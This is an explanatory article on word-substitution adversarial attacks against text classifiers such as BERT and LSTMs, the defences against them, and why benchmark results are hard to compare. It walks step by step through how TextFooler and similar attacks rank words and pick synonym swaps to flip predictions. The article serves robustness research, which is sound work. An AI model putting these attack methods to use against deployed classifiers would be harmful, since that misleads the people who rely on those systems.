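# How benchmarks with common attack settings re-tested defences of text classifiers

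## Word substitution attacks, the defences against them, and why results could not be compared

A word substitution attack searches for word swaps that change a text classifier's answer but are meant to preserve the text's meaning. From 2018 onwards, researchers published such attacks and soon defences against them, typically with large reported gains. But each team chose its own attacks, rules for what an attack could change and way of counting successes, so by 2021 nobody could tell from the published numbers which defence worked best. Several groups have since built benchmarks that run many defences against the same attacks under the same rules.

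### From words to class scores

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of four topics for a news item. It first converts each word into a word vector, which is a list of numbers, often a few hundred long. Words with similar uses tend to have vectors that lie close together. A neural network turns the sequence of vectors into one raw score per class, and a last step rescales the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier chooses the class with the highest score. In the "black-box" setting, an attacker can submit texts and read the class scores but has no access to the network itself. Most of the attacks below work in this setting.

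An adversarial example in text is an altered text that a classifier assigns to the wrong class, although a human reader would still give it the original one. An attacker can shift every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice, but any change of word is visible. An attack on text therefore needs constraints, which are the rules an altered text must satisfy to count. It also needs a search method for choosing which words to change and in what order, and a synonym set for each word, which lists the allowed replacements.

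The classifiers in this literature are mostly small. Some are LSTMs (networks that process a text word by word) or convolutional networks. Others are versions of BERT, an encoder that Google pre-trained on a large body of text and that users fine-tune for one task. BERT's base version has about 110 million parameters, and its results can't be used to predict how the large generative models of 2026 behave. Encoders are still useful for narrow classification tasks, such as sentiment classification and paraphrase detection. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, built their benchmark on BERT and its relatives because these were more accurate on unaltered text than two generative models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Phi-3 with 3.8 billion. Both are small by current standards, so the comparison excludes the strongest generative models.

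### One attack, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which became a standard attack. One of the paper's examples is a one-sentence film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The word swaps below come from the paper, but the scores and the order of the swaps are invented to show the arithmetic.

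Suppose the classifier gives the review a score of 0.95 for "negative". The algorithm deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier again. Without "contrived" the score falls to 0.70, without "situations" to 0.80, without "totally" to 0.83, and without "cast" only to 0.94. The importance of a word *w* in a text *X* with class *Y* is the size of that fall:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

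Here F_Y is the score for class *Y*. If deleting a word flips the label, the formula also adds the rise in the new class's score, which raises that word's rank. The attack removes words such as "the" and "when" from the list because replacing them would make the text ungrammatical.

The algorithm then replaces words one at a time, starting with "contrived". It collects up to 50 of the nearest words in a vector space built for finding synonyms, and keeps those whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.7 (two vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1). It discards candidates with a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, uses a separate model to turn the old and new sentences into vectors, and discards the candidate if the two vectors are too far apart. The classifier scores the sentences that are left. Suppose "engineered" lowers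 the score the most, to 0.74. The algorithm keeps that swap and moves on to "situations", where "circumstances" lowers the score to 0.58. Replacing "totally" with "fully" then lowers it to 0.46, which flips the label to "positive" and ends the search. If several candidates had flipped the label at that point, the algorithm would have kept the one that left the sentence most similar to the original.

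The review now reads: "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." It is still a bad review.

The search is greedy, meaning that it makes the most harmful swap available at each word and never revisits that choice, which keeps the number of queries low. Against BERT on one-sentence film reviews, Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries per review and cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing 16.7% of the words. The ranking step accounts for much of this drop. When they changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

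Other greedy attacks vary the two steps. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) mixes near-synonyms with four kinds of deliberate misspelling, such as "fo0lish" for "foolish", and uses whichever change lowers the score most. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, and takes replacements from BERT's own predictions for that position. These replacements fit the context but can be antonyms. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, which draws synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and can also swap names of people or places. It ranks words by combining each one's importance with how much its best replacement lowers the score. In one of the paper's examples, changing only "funny" to "laughable" moved the model from rating a review 97%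 positive to rating it 75% negative.

The main alternative to greedy search is the genetic attack of 2018. It evolves a population of altered texts over many rounds and needs many more queries than greedy search does.

### The families of defence

The simplest defence is to attack the training texts, add the successful attacks to the training data under their correct labels, and train again. Jin and colleagues tried this and raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.5% to 18.7%. One reason to expect modest gains is that a training set can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible alterations. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) puts their number at about 6^108 for an average review in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews.

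Embedding-space adversarial training changes the word vectors instead of the text. It shifts them up to a small distance in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. The shifted vectors need not match real words, so the method needs no synonym list. FreeLB, the method of this type that matters most later on, was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than to defend against attacks.

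A third family restricts the shifts to the region that a word's synonyms span. If the synonyms of a word have vectors v_1 to v_T, the region (their convex hull) contains every weighted average

w_1 v_1 + … + w_T v_T, with all weights at least 0 and summing to 1.

ASCC, from Dong and colleagues, searches this region for the point that increases the model's error most, with a penalty that pushes the search towards an actual word. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces DNE. During training, DNE starts from random points in a wider region that includes synonyms of synonyms, and moves them towards higher error. At test time, it averages the model's answers over several random points.

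Certified defences come with a proof that no substitution from a stated set can change a given prediction. The proof does not cover substitutions outside that set.

Regularisation methods change the training target or the loss and do not require a synonym list or a particular network. Label smoothing, for example, discourages extreme confidence by training the model towards a probability such as 90% for the correct class instead of 100%. Wang and Lin favour regularisation methods because they carry over easily from classification to other language tasks.

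### Settings that did not match

When Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced the TextDefender benchmark in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, they complained that attack settings in earlier defence papers were far from standard. Attacks drew synonyms from different sources and had different limits on the number of queries and the share of words they could change. Most attack algorithms had no limit on that share, and some would change every word in a text if needed to fool the classifier. Most defences had also been tested against only a few attacks.

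Each of these choices can change a score substantially. Zhou and colleagues ran the genetic attack with and without a language-model filter, which rejects replacements that do not fit the context and removed 65% of the candidates on average. On AG News, a set of short news items, an undefended LSTM kept 52.8% accuracy with the filter and 9.8% without it. The ranking of defences can also depend on the attack. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, they compared DNE with a crude baseline that replaces words with random synonyms, both applied to BERT. Under PWWS the baseline scored slightly higher, 72.7% to 71.7%, but under the unfiltered genetic attack it scored only 27.0%, compared with 61.6% for DNE.

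Query budgets differed just as widely. In the BERT-Attack experiments, Li and colleagues counted an average of 454 queries per IMDB review for their own attack, 1,134 for TextFooler and 6,493 for the genetic attack. They tested the genetic attack on only 50 reviews and the other two attacks on 1,000. An accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about ±14 percentage points when measured on 50 texts and about ±3 points on 1,000.

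Two defence papers from this period, on RSE and ASCC, illustrate the problem. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) proposed RSE, which replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms both during training and at test time. Both papers used the PWWS attack and IMDB reviews cut to 300 words.

| | Wang and Wang (RSE) | Dong and colleagues (ASCC) |
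|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Random swaps, Textfool (an older synonym attack), PWWS | Genetic attack (population 60, 40 rounds, language-model filter), PWWS without filter |
| Replacements in PWWS | Synonyms, with name swaps switched off | Word list from the genetic attack, also used to train the defence |
| Datasets | IMDB, AG News, Yahoo! Answers | IMDB, SNLI |
| Texts attacked | 1,000 per dataset, equal numbers per class | 1,000 random from IMDB, all 9,824 from SNLI |
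| Measures | Accuracy, loss of accuracy, attack success rate | Accuracy |
| Undefended two-way LSTM on IMDB, no attack | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Same model under PWWS | 27.3% | 0.2% |
| With the paper's defence, under PWWS | 79.3% | 77.1% |

The table does not reliably show whether RSE or ASCC is the better defence, because the two attacks were evidently not equally strong. In the last row, RSE is slightly ahead, though a gap of two points on 1,000 texts is within sampling error. Measured by the gain over the undefended model, ASCC is ahead by about 25 points. The two undefended models were of the same type and within a point of each other on unaltered reviews, yet under attacks of the same name, one kept more than a quarter of its accuracy and the other almost none. The RSE experiment looks like the outlier, because Ren and colleagues had brought their own two-way LSTM down to 2.0% with PWWS,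 and Zhou and colleagues got an ordinary LSTM down to 0.2%. The word list and the missing name swaps are possible causes, but their effects cannot be separated from those of differences in the models or the code using the published numbers.

The shared word list in the ASCC column is a separate problem. The defender has trained on the same replacements that the attacker will use, so the setting is a lenient test of protection against a real attacker. Dong and colleagues followed an established setting to compare fairly with an earlier certified defence. A certified defence needs a specified list because its proof must cover a definite set of substitutions.

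In the TextDefender experiments, Li and colleagues measured how much defences gain from having the attacker's synonym set. On AG News, an undefended BERT kept 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler. Training with the attacker's synonym set raised that to 44.9% for DNE and 39.0% for ASCC. When the defender had to build its synonym set from a different source, accuracy was 28.7% for DNE and 28.2% for ASCC, so more than half of each gain had depended on sharing the attacker's set.

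## Accuracy under attack, success rate and perturbation rate: how the choice of measure changes the ranking

Two defences can change places even when they face the same attack under the same rules, because researchers count the results in different ways. The main measures come from three counts. Suppose a researcher tests a model on *n* texts. The model classifies *c* of them correctly before the attack, and *r* of those *c* are still correct after the attack has tried each one. Then:

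- clean accuracy = c / n
- accuracy under attack = r / n
- attack success rate = (c − r) / c

The success rate has a smaller denominator than accuracy under attack because attack software normally skips texts that the model already gets wrong. TextAttack is an open-source library that runs published attacks. Its documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives an example with 200 film-review sentences. An LSTM misclassified 43 of them, so its clean accuracy was 157/200, or 78.5%. The library attacked the other 157 and changed the model's prediction on 128. The model still classified 29 correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 29/200, or 14.5%, and the attack's success rate was 128/157, or 81.5%.

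Any two of these measures determine the third, provided they refer to the same texts:

success rate = 1 − accuracy under attack / clean accuracy

For the LSTM, 1 − 14.5/78.5 again gives 81.5%. By this formula, if two models have the same accuracy under attack, the one with lower clean accuracy has a lower attack success rate and so appears better.

Wang and Lin add a performance drop rate, which is 1 minus the number of correct answers after the attack divided by the number before it. For a classifier, this is the same as the attack success rate. In their experiments on SST-2, a set of one-sentence film reviews, undefended BERT's accuracy fell from 91.54% to 6.59% under TextFooler, a drop rate of 92.8%. BERT classified 1,667 of the 1,821 test sentences correctly before the attack and 120 after it, so the attack succeeded on 1,547 of 1,667, which is also 92.8%. Where their tables show both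 measures, the average drop rate is the mean of the success rates in the same row, so a defence that leads on both has only one result in its favour.

Two further measures describe the attacker's effort. The perturbation rate of an altered text is the number of changed words divided by the length of the text. The query count is the number of times the attack queries the model for its scores. Papers usually report the average of each over many texts.

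### Rankings that turn over

In the TextDefender experiments, Li and colleagues reported both accuracy under attack and attack success rate, which don't always rank defences in the same order. On AG News under TextFooler, a BERT trained with data augmentation, which adds attacked texts to the training set, kept 38.6% accuracy. RanMASK, a certified defence that averages the model's scores over many randomly masked copies of a text, kept 37.9%. Augmentation therefore ranks higher on accuracy under attack, but it ranks lower on success rate because the attack succeeded slightly more often against it (58.9%) than against RanMASK (58.7%). The order changes because RanMASK had lower clean accuracy, 91.7% compared with 94.4% for augmentation, and so had fewer correct answers to lose.

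FreeLB and DNE also swap places on IMDB. FreeLB kept more accuracy under TextFooler (29.4%, compared with 28.0% for DNE), but the attack's success rate was slightly lower on DNE (68.2%, compared with 68.3% for FreeLB). This swap is less reliable, though, because it depends on the sample of reviews attacked. Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set (93.0% for FreeLB, 90.4% for DNE) but ran the attacks on 1,000 random reviews. Success rates calculated from the whole-set accuracy are 68.4% for FreeLB and 69.0% for DNE, which puts FreeLB ahead on both measures. DNE's published success rate implies that it classified only about 88% of the 1,000 sampled reviews correctly before the attack.

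Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, removed that ambiguity by attacking entire test sets, but the ranking of FreeLB and DNE still depends on the measure. On MR, another set of one-sentence film reviews, FreeLB does better than DNE on accuracy under TextFooler (7.32% against 7.04%) but worse on attack success rate (91.52% against 91.46%, where lower is better). The accuracy gap amounts to three sentences out of 1,066.

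Which defence ranks first sometimes depends on the measure. The same paper introduces PURE, a defence that removes the dominant direction from the vectors BERT produces for the words of a text. On SICK, a set of sentence pairs for testing inference, the PWWS attack has its lowest success rate against PURE, 53.04%, followed by 53.30% against PGD, a form of embedding-space adversarial training. But PGD has the higher accuracy under attack, 40.28% compared with 39.58% for PURE.

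A larger gap appears in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which introduces FTML, a method that trains word vectors so that synonyms lie close together. The paper compares FTML with IBP, a certified defence that computes the range of outputs a set of substitutions can produce. With a convolutional network on IMDB, FTML kept 81.1% accuracy under PWWS and IBP kept 75.9%, which the paper counts as a gain of 5.2 points. The attack success rates, calculated from the accuracies, are 7.9% for FTML and 7.1% for IBP, so IBP is slightly ahead on that measure.

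Writing accuracy under attack as a product shows where the 5.2 points come from:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

FTML's accuracy under attack is 88.1% × 0.921 and IBP's is 81.7% × 0.929, where the first factor is clean accuracy and the second is the share of correct answers that survive the attack. FTML's lead comes entirely from its higher clean accuracy. It is the better classifier to have under attack, but the figures don't show that its correct answers are harder to overturn. The second factor probably also makes the less accurate model look more robust than it is. Clean errors tend to fall on ambiguous texts, which are also the easiest to flip, so a model that gets them wrong from the start has some of the easiest targets left out of its count.

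Accuracy under attack is more useful than success rate for choosing a classifier, because it counts every wrong answer, whether or not an attacker caused it. Success rate is better for isolating the attack's effect, for example when comparing datasets on which models have very different clean accuracies.

Accuracy under attack and attack success rate should both be reported alongside clean accuracy. A classifier that calls every review positive is right on 50% of a balanced test set, and no word swap can change its answer. Its accuracy under attack is therefore also 50%, and the attack's success rate is zero. On IMDB under TextFooler, this useless classifier would beat every defence that Li and colleagues tested, the best of which kept 45.3% accuracy.

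### How large a gap has to be

If a model survives the attack on a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen texts, the usual 95% margin of sampling error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.386 and n = 1,000, the margin is 3.0 percentage points either way. Data augmentation's score on AG News could plausibly be anything from 35.6% to 41.6%, and RanMASK's 37.9% is well inside that range. If each defence had its own random sample, the margin on the difference between them would be larger, about 4.3 points.

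Testing both defences on the same texts makes the comparison more precise, because only the texts where one model withstands the attack and the other doesn't affect the difference between them. Even so, a lead of 0.7 points is seven texts out of 1,000. It would be statistically significant only if the two models' outcomes differed on about ten texts or fewer, which is unlikely for models trained so differently.

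So the swap between augmentation and RanMASK is best read as a tie on both measures, as is the swap between FreeLB and DNE. FTML's lead over IBP, however, is clear on one measure. The gap of 5.2 points is larger than the margin on the difference, about 3.6 points, but the gap in success rate is only 0.8 points, well within its margin of about 2.5, and so counts as a tie.

Wang and Lin argue for attacking the entire test set instead of a sample. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack are then measured on the same texts, so the algebra holds exactly. On MR, however, this adds little precision, because the test set has only 1,066 sentences and the margin of error is about the same as with a sample of 1,000.

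These margins also account only for the choice of texts. Retraining a defence from a different random start gives a somewhat different model, but the tables discussed here give one figure per defence and no spread across training runs. A gap just outside the sampling margin could disappear if the defences were retrained.

### One name, several denominators

Li and colleagues define the success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by "the number of all texts attempted". That could mean all 1,000 sampled texts or only those the attack did not skip. RanMASK's figures on AG News, 91.7% clean and 37.9% under attack, settle the question:

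- If the denominator were all texts, the success rate would be 91.7 − 37.9 = 53.8%.
- If the initial errors also counted as successes, it would be 100 − 37.9 = 62.1%.
- If the attack skips the initial errors, it is 1 − 37.9/91.7 = 58.7%.

The published figure is 58.7%, so "attempted" has to mean correctly classified beforehand.

The name "accuracy under attack" has the same problem. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) calculate it on 1,000 texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, which makes it r/c, or 1 minus the success rate. The documentation for a Holistic AI software library gives the same formula for "adversarial accuracy". Under this definition, the LSTM in the TextAttack example would score 18.5% instead of 14.5%.

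The ratio r/c is a valid measure, but it measures something different from accuracy under attack, and it can exceed clean accuracy. In the S-GBT results, a convolutional network on IMDB has a clean accuracy of 79.4% and an accuracy of 80.3% under PWWS. If both figures had the same denominator, an attack that can only turn right answers into wrong ones could not raise accuracy.

The difference matters because the S-GBT row of that table reports r/c, while the other rows, judging by the earlier papers' descriptions, report r/n. S-GBT is a training method that limits how sharply a model's output can bend as its input changes. It extends GBM, which limits only how fast the output changes, from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025). The table's GBM figures are the same as in that paper, and its figures for the other defences exactly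 match those in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*. Both papers describe attacks on 1,000 randomly sampled test texts, and neither mentions keeping only the texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

Multiplying the S-GBT scores by clean accuracy makes them comparable. The table shows the results for PSO, an attack that searches over combinations of word swaps instead of choosing them one at a time. The last two columns are differences in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

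| Dataset and network | S-GBT clean accuracy | S-GBT under attack, as published | S-GBT under attack, share of all texts | GBM under attack | Published gain over GBM | Restated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 79.4 | 92.3 | 73.3 | 84.3 | +8.0 | −11.0 |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | 88.4 | 92.4 | 81.7 | 84.3 | +8.1 | −2.6 |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 63.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 | 67.3 | +23.4 | −9.9 |
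| Yahoo! Answers, two-way LSTM | 66.4 | 89.8 | 59.6 | 68.6 | +21.2 | −9.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 23.4 points becomes a loss of about 10 points. All twelve such comparisons with GBM, which use three attacks, turn negative. The three for the LSTM on IMDB are within sampling error, but the other nine are well outside it.

Converting in the other direction gives nearly the same result, even though the first conversion could favour GBM, whose clean accuracy is higher. If GBM's scores are divided by its clean accuracy, so that both methods are on r/c, GBM leads in eleven of the twelve comparisons and S-GBT leads in the other by 0.4 points. Either denominator would have allowed a consistent comparison if every row had used it.

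### Using the algebra to find errors

Any two of clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and success rate determine the third, so a reader can check any table that prints all three. In the results of Li and colleagues, one row for PGD-K (PGD with several steps per update) is inconsistent. It gives 45.2% accuracy under attack and a success rate of 55.3%, which would require a clean accuracy of 101%. The clean accuracy in that row is 95.2%, so the success rate should be about 52.5%. FreeLB has a success rate of 51.7% at the same setting, so the correction reduces its apparent lead over PGD-K from 3.6 points to less than one.

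Another mismatch affects a claim about first place. Wang and Lin introduce TTSO++, which makes a model less confident by dividing its raw scores by a large number (the temperature) during training. They say it has the lowest attack success rate on both of their commonsense question sets. On SIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, they report a clean accuracy of 72.22%, an accuracy of 63.01% under TextFooler and a success rate of 11.36%, but the two accuracies give a success rate of 12.75%. The other SIQA rows are consistent to within rounding, including the one for TAVAT, a form of embedding-space adversarial training with a success rate of 12.44%. If the accuracies for TTSO++ are right, it therefore comes second to TAVAT on success rate, though still first on accuracy under attack. If one of the accuracies is wrong, the claim may stand.

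Converting between measures does not make results comparable when the attacks differ. Bouri and Saoud report that a BERT model with GBM kept 90.6% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, and they list this beside TextDefender's figures, such as 45.3% for FreeLB++, a variant of FreeLB that does not limit the size of the embedding shifts. The GBM test used TextFooler's default settings and 500 reviews, while the FreeLB++ test used 1,000 reviews and an attack that could change at most 10% of the words. Their table also gives an accuracy of 9.5% for SAFER, a certified defence that uses random synonym swaps, whereas Li and colleagues had measured 39.5%.

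In that table, only Text-CRS, another certified defence, is compared with GBM under matching settings. GBM does better on both measures, with accuracy under attack of 90.6% against 84.4% and implied attack success rates of 1.6% against 7.8%. The 6.2-point gap is larger than the sampling error for 500 texts.

### Averages that leave out the failed attacks

Perturbation rate and query count can also mislead when the average covers only successful attacks. A higher figure should indicate a stronger defence, because the attacker had to change more words or send more queries. But if a defence blocks the attacks that need the most changes and queries, those attacks drop out of the average, which can lower both figures and make the defence look weaker.

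In an invented example, an attack on an undefended model flips its predictions on all 100 texts. Sixty of the texts are easy, each needing 50 queries and changes to 5% of the words. The other 40 are hard, each needing 300 queries and changes to 20% of the words. The successful attacks therefore average 150 queries and a perturbation rate of 11%. If a defence protects all 40 hard texts but none of the easy ones, the averages fall to 50 queries and 5%, because only attacks on the easy texts still succeed. By both measures the model now looks easier to attack, although its accuracy under attack has risen from zero to 40%.

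For queries, the simple remedy is to average over all attempts, because failed attacks also have a query count. If each failure in the example took 500 queries, the average over all 100 attempts would be 230, which correctly shows that the attacker had to do more work.

A failed attack has no perturbation rate comparable to that of a successful one, because none of the changes it tried flipped the classifier's prediction. It is sensible to limit the share of words an attack may change and count how many predictions flip within that limit, as Li and colleagues did with limits of 30% on AG News and 10% on IMDB. Repeating the count at several limits would show how accuracy falls as the attacker is allowed to change more words.

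Published definitions do not make clear whether an average includes failed attacks. Wang and Lin count the queries an attack needs to achieve success, which suggests that failures are left out. Li and colleagues use the average number of times the attacker queries the model, which suggests that failures are included. OpenAttack, the toolkit that ran the attacks for S-GBT, stores a count for every text whether or not the attack succeeded. TextAttack's worked example gives averages of 15.5% of words changed and 32.7 queries over "157 successful attacks". But 157 attacks were attempted and only 128 succeeded, so a reader can't tell whether the averages include the 29 failures.

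Query counts and accuracy under attack can rank defences in opposite orders. In the AG News results of Li and colleagues, ASCC kept 37.0% accuracy under TextBugger, compared with 23.5% for undefended BERT, yet the attack used fewer queries against ASCC (307) than against BERT (321). Under TextFooler, the attack used 583 queries per text against RanMASK and only 419 against FreeLB++, but FreeLB++ kept 51.5% accuracy and RanMASK 37.9%. That 13.6-point gap is far outside sampling error. A high query count hinders an attacker who pays for each query or faces a limit on them, but it is a poor guide to how many texts the model will still classify correctly.

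### The figures that are enough

A reader can recompute the main measures from three counts taken on the same texts: the number sampled, the number correct before the attack and the number still correct after it. For FreeLB on MR under TextFooler, Wang and colleagues' percentages correspond to 1,066, 920 and 78. These counts give a clean accuracy of 86.30%, an accuracy under attack of 7.32% with a sampling margin of 1.6 points, and a success rate and performance drop rate of 91.52% each. A clean accuracy measured on different texts can't replace the number correct before the attack, as the case of DNE on IMDB showed.

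To compare two defences properly, a paper also needs to report the number of texts on which only the first withstood the attack and the number on which only the second did. To measure the attacker's effort, it needs to report total queries separately for successful and failed attacks, and the average perturbation rate over successful attacks together with the limit on changed words.

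## Comparing attacks with the constraints held fixed: TextAttack and the re-evaluation of TextFooler

Even a paper that reports every count can mislead, because an attack's success rate depends on which alterations the attack is allowed to make. New attacks often combine a new search method with new constraints, so a higher success rate can come from a better search or from looser constraints. In 2020 a group based at the University of Virginia built software that separates the search method from the constraints, and used it to re-examine TextFooler. Most of TextFooler's success disappeared once the constraints were strict enough for human judges to agree that the altered text kept its meaning.

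### An attack in four parts

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides every attack into four parts: a goal function, constraints, a transformation and a search method. The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, for example whether the classifier now assigns a wrong class. The transformation generates possible changes, such as replacing a word with one of its neighbours in a vector space.

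The library's code keeps these parts separate, so a researcher can replace one and leave the other three alone. To turn TextFooler against a translation system, for instance, only the goal function has to change. The library calls a complete set of four parts a recipe. These are its recipes for TextFooler and for the genetic attack of 2018:

| Part | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong class | Any wrong class |
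| Transformation | Swap a word for one of its 50 nearest neighbours in a synonym vector space | The same, with the 8 nearest |
| Constraints: meaning | Cosine similarity of the two words at least 0.5; sentence-encoder similarity at least 0.84 | Squared distance between the two word vectors at most 0.5 |
| Constraints: grammar and fluency | Same part of speech, though nouns and verbs may replace each other | A language model keeps the four likeliest replacements at each position |
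| Constraints: amount of change | No limit | At most 20% of words |
| Search method | Greedy, with words ranked by the effect of deleting them | Genetic, with a population of 60 and up to 20 rounds |

Both recipes also leave very common words alone and never change the same word twice. The two word thresholds look alike but are on different scales. For vectors *u* and *v* of length 1, separated by an angle θ,

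|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos θ

A squared distance of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.75, which makes the genetic attack's constraint on single words considerably stricter than TextFooler's.

Writing out the settings also reveals some that are easy to miss. The TextFooler recipe sets the word-similarity threshold at 0.5, whereas Jin and colleagues reported 0.7. It applies its sentence encoder to a window of 15 words and skips any text shorter than that, so the shortest film reviews get no sentence-level check. For longer texts, it compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so small shifts in meaning can accumulate.

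Morris and colleagues ran TextAttack's attack recipes on the library's own pre-trained models. Against BERT on MR, a dataset of one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler succeeded on 88.7% of texts and a faster variant of the genetic attack succeeded on 40.7%. The two recipes differ in their transformations and constraints as well as their searches, so the gap can't be attributed to the searches alone.

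### Did the altered texts keep to the rules?

In a companion paper, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day:

- Semantics: the meaning must stay the same, which rules out "a winter's day".
- Grammaticality: the change must not introduce errors, which rules out "Shall I compares thee".
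- Overlap: the characters must stay close to the original, which limits misspellings such as "5umm3r's".
- Non-suspicion: a reader must not suspect tampering, which rules out "Am I gonna compare thee".

Which constraints matter depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs correct grammar, but someone distributing a pirated PDF may not care if readers notice the alterations, because the readers want the file.

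TextFooler and the genetic attack both aim to preserve meaning and grammar and to avoid suspicion. To check whether they preserve meaning, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful alterations for each combination of attack and dataset and had ten crowdworkers rate each one. The workers saw both texts and rated the statement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They were given this wording because earlier studies had asked how similar two texts were, and people tend to call sentences similar when most of the words match, even if the meanings differ.

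TextFooler's alterations averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the paper proposes. The classifier made no real error in some of TextFooler's successes. For example, one review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". When TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive, as a human reader's might have.

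The ratings are noisy. On average only about five of the ten workers chose the same option, and the survey had no trap questions to catch careless workers. Random clicking would pull every average towards 3, so the true score for TextFooler may be somewhat higher than 3.28, but it can't explain a score below 3. The two averages also don't rank the attacks reliably, because the TextFooler examples came from BERT on three datasets and those from the genetic attack came from an LSTM on IMDB.

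The paper checks grammar with LanguageTool, a rule-based tool, which found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's alterations and 32% of the genetic attack's. Crowdworkers also guessed which film reviews in a mixed set were original and which were altered, as a test of whether the alterations raised suspicion. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but took 43% of the altered reviews for originals.

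### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its constraints until people agreed that the meaning was preserved. They first asked crowdworkers about pairs of words and used the answers to set the minimum cosine similarity between an original word and its replacement at 0.9. With that minimum, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 texts at each. At 0.98 the judges agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. This 0.98 is not on the same scale as TextFooler's 0.84, because the adjusted attack uses a different sentence encoder. Finally, they added LanguageTool to reject any swap that introduced a grammatical error.

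The table shows results on BERT for four datasets, including Yelp, a set of customer reviews. The last three rows come from an ablation in which the researchers removed one constraint at a time from the adjusted attack.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – |
| Meaning rating, adjusted attack | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – |
| Success rate (%), TextFooler | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
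| Success rate (%), adjusted attack | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| … without the word threshold | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 |
| … without the sentence threshold | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| … without the grammar check | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

The attack's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Crowdworkers also found the new alterations harder to spot: their guesses on film reviews were correct 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%. Some real failures remained. For example, BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but classified it as positive when "film" was changed to "films".

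The ablation shows that the word threshold restricts the attack most. Without it, the success rate on IMDB returns to TextFooler's level, even with the sentence threshold and grammar check still in force. On MR, removing it recovers only about half of the loss. The ablation doesn't show how much of the fall each constraint caused. On IMDB, the gains from removing each constraint separately add up to 105 points, far more than the 71 that the attack lost, so the constraints must overlap. On MR, the gains add up to 61 points, less than the 76 lost, so some alterations become possible only when the attacker can break two constraints at once.

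The table's 86.6% for TextFooler on MR is exactly the success rate implied by the accuracies that Jin and colleagues published, so the "before" figures probably come at least partly from the original paper rather than a new run. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on their own BERT for a later experiment, it succeeded on 91.1% of the reviews, which would make the fall to 10.6% even larger.

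The paper concludes that BERT is relatively robust to existing synonym attacks when the attacks must preserve meaning and grammar. That seems right for these attacks, but the low success rates don't measure how often a meaning-preserving attack exists. A threshold of 0.9 presumably also excludes many swaps that readers would accept, and nobody counted those.

### The same constraints, a different search

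Morris and colleagues could now compare the genetic attack fairly with TextFooler. They ran the genetic search and TextFooler's greedy search against BERT on 1,000 film reviews, with the same constraints on both.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1 | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0 | 3,226 |
| Adjusted | Greedy | 10.6 | 27 |
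| Adjusted | Genetic | 12.0 | 4,432 |

TextFooler's apparent lead was due to its looser constraints. Under those constraints, the genetic search beats the greedy search by 3.9 points, which is outside sampling error. Under the adjusted constraints, it leads by 1.4 points, which is within sampling error. The greedy search's real advantage is efficiency, since the genetic search needs at least 40 times as many queries. Changing the search shifts the success rate by a few points at most, while changing the constraints shifts it by about 80.

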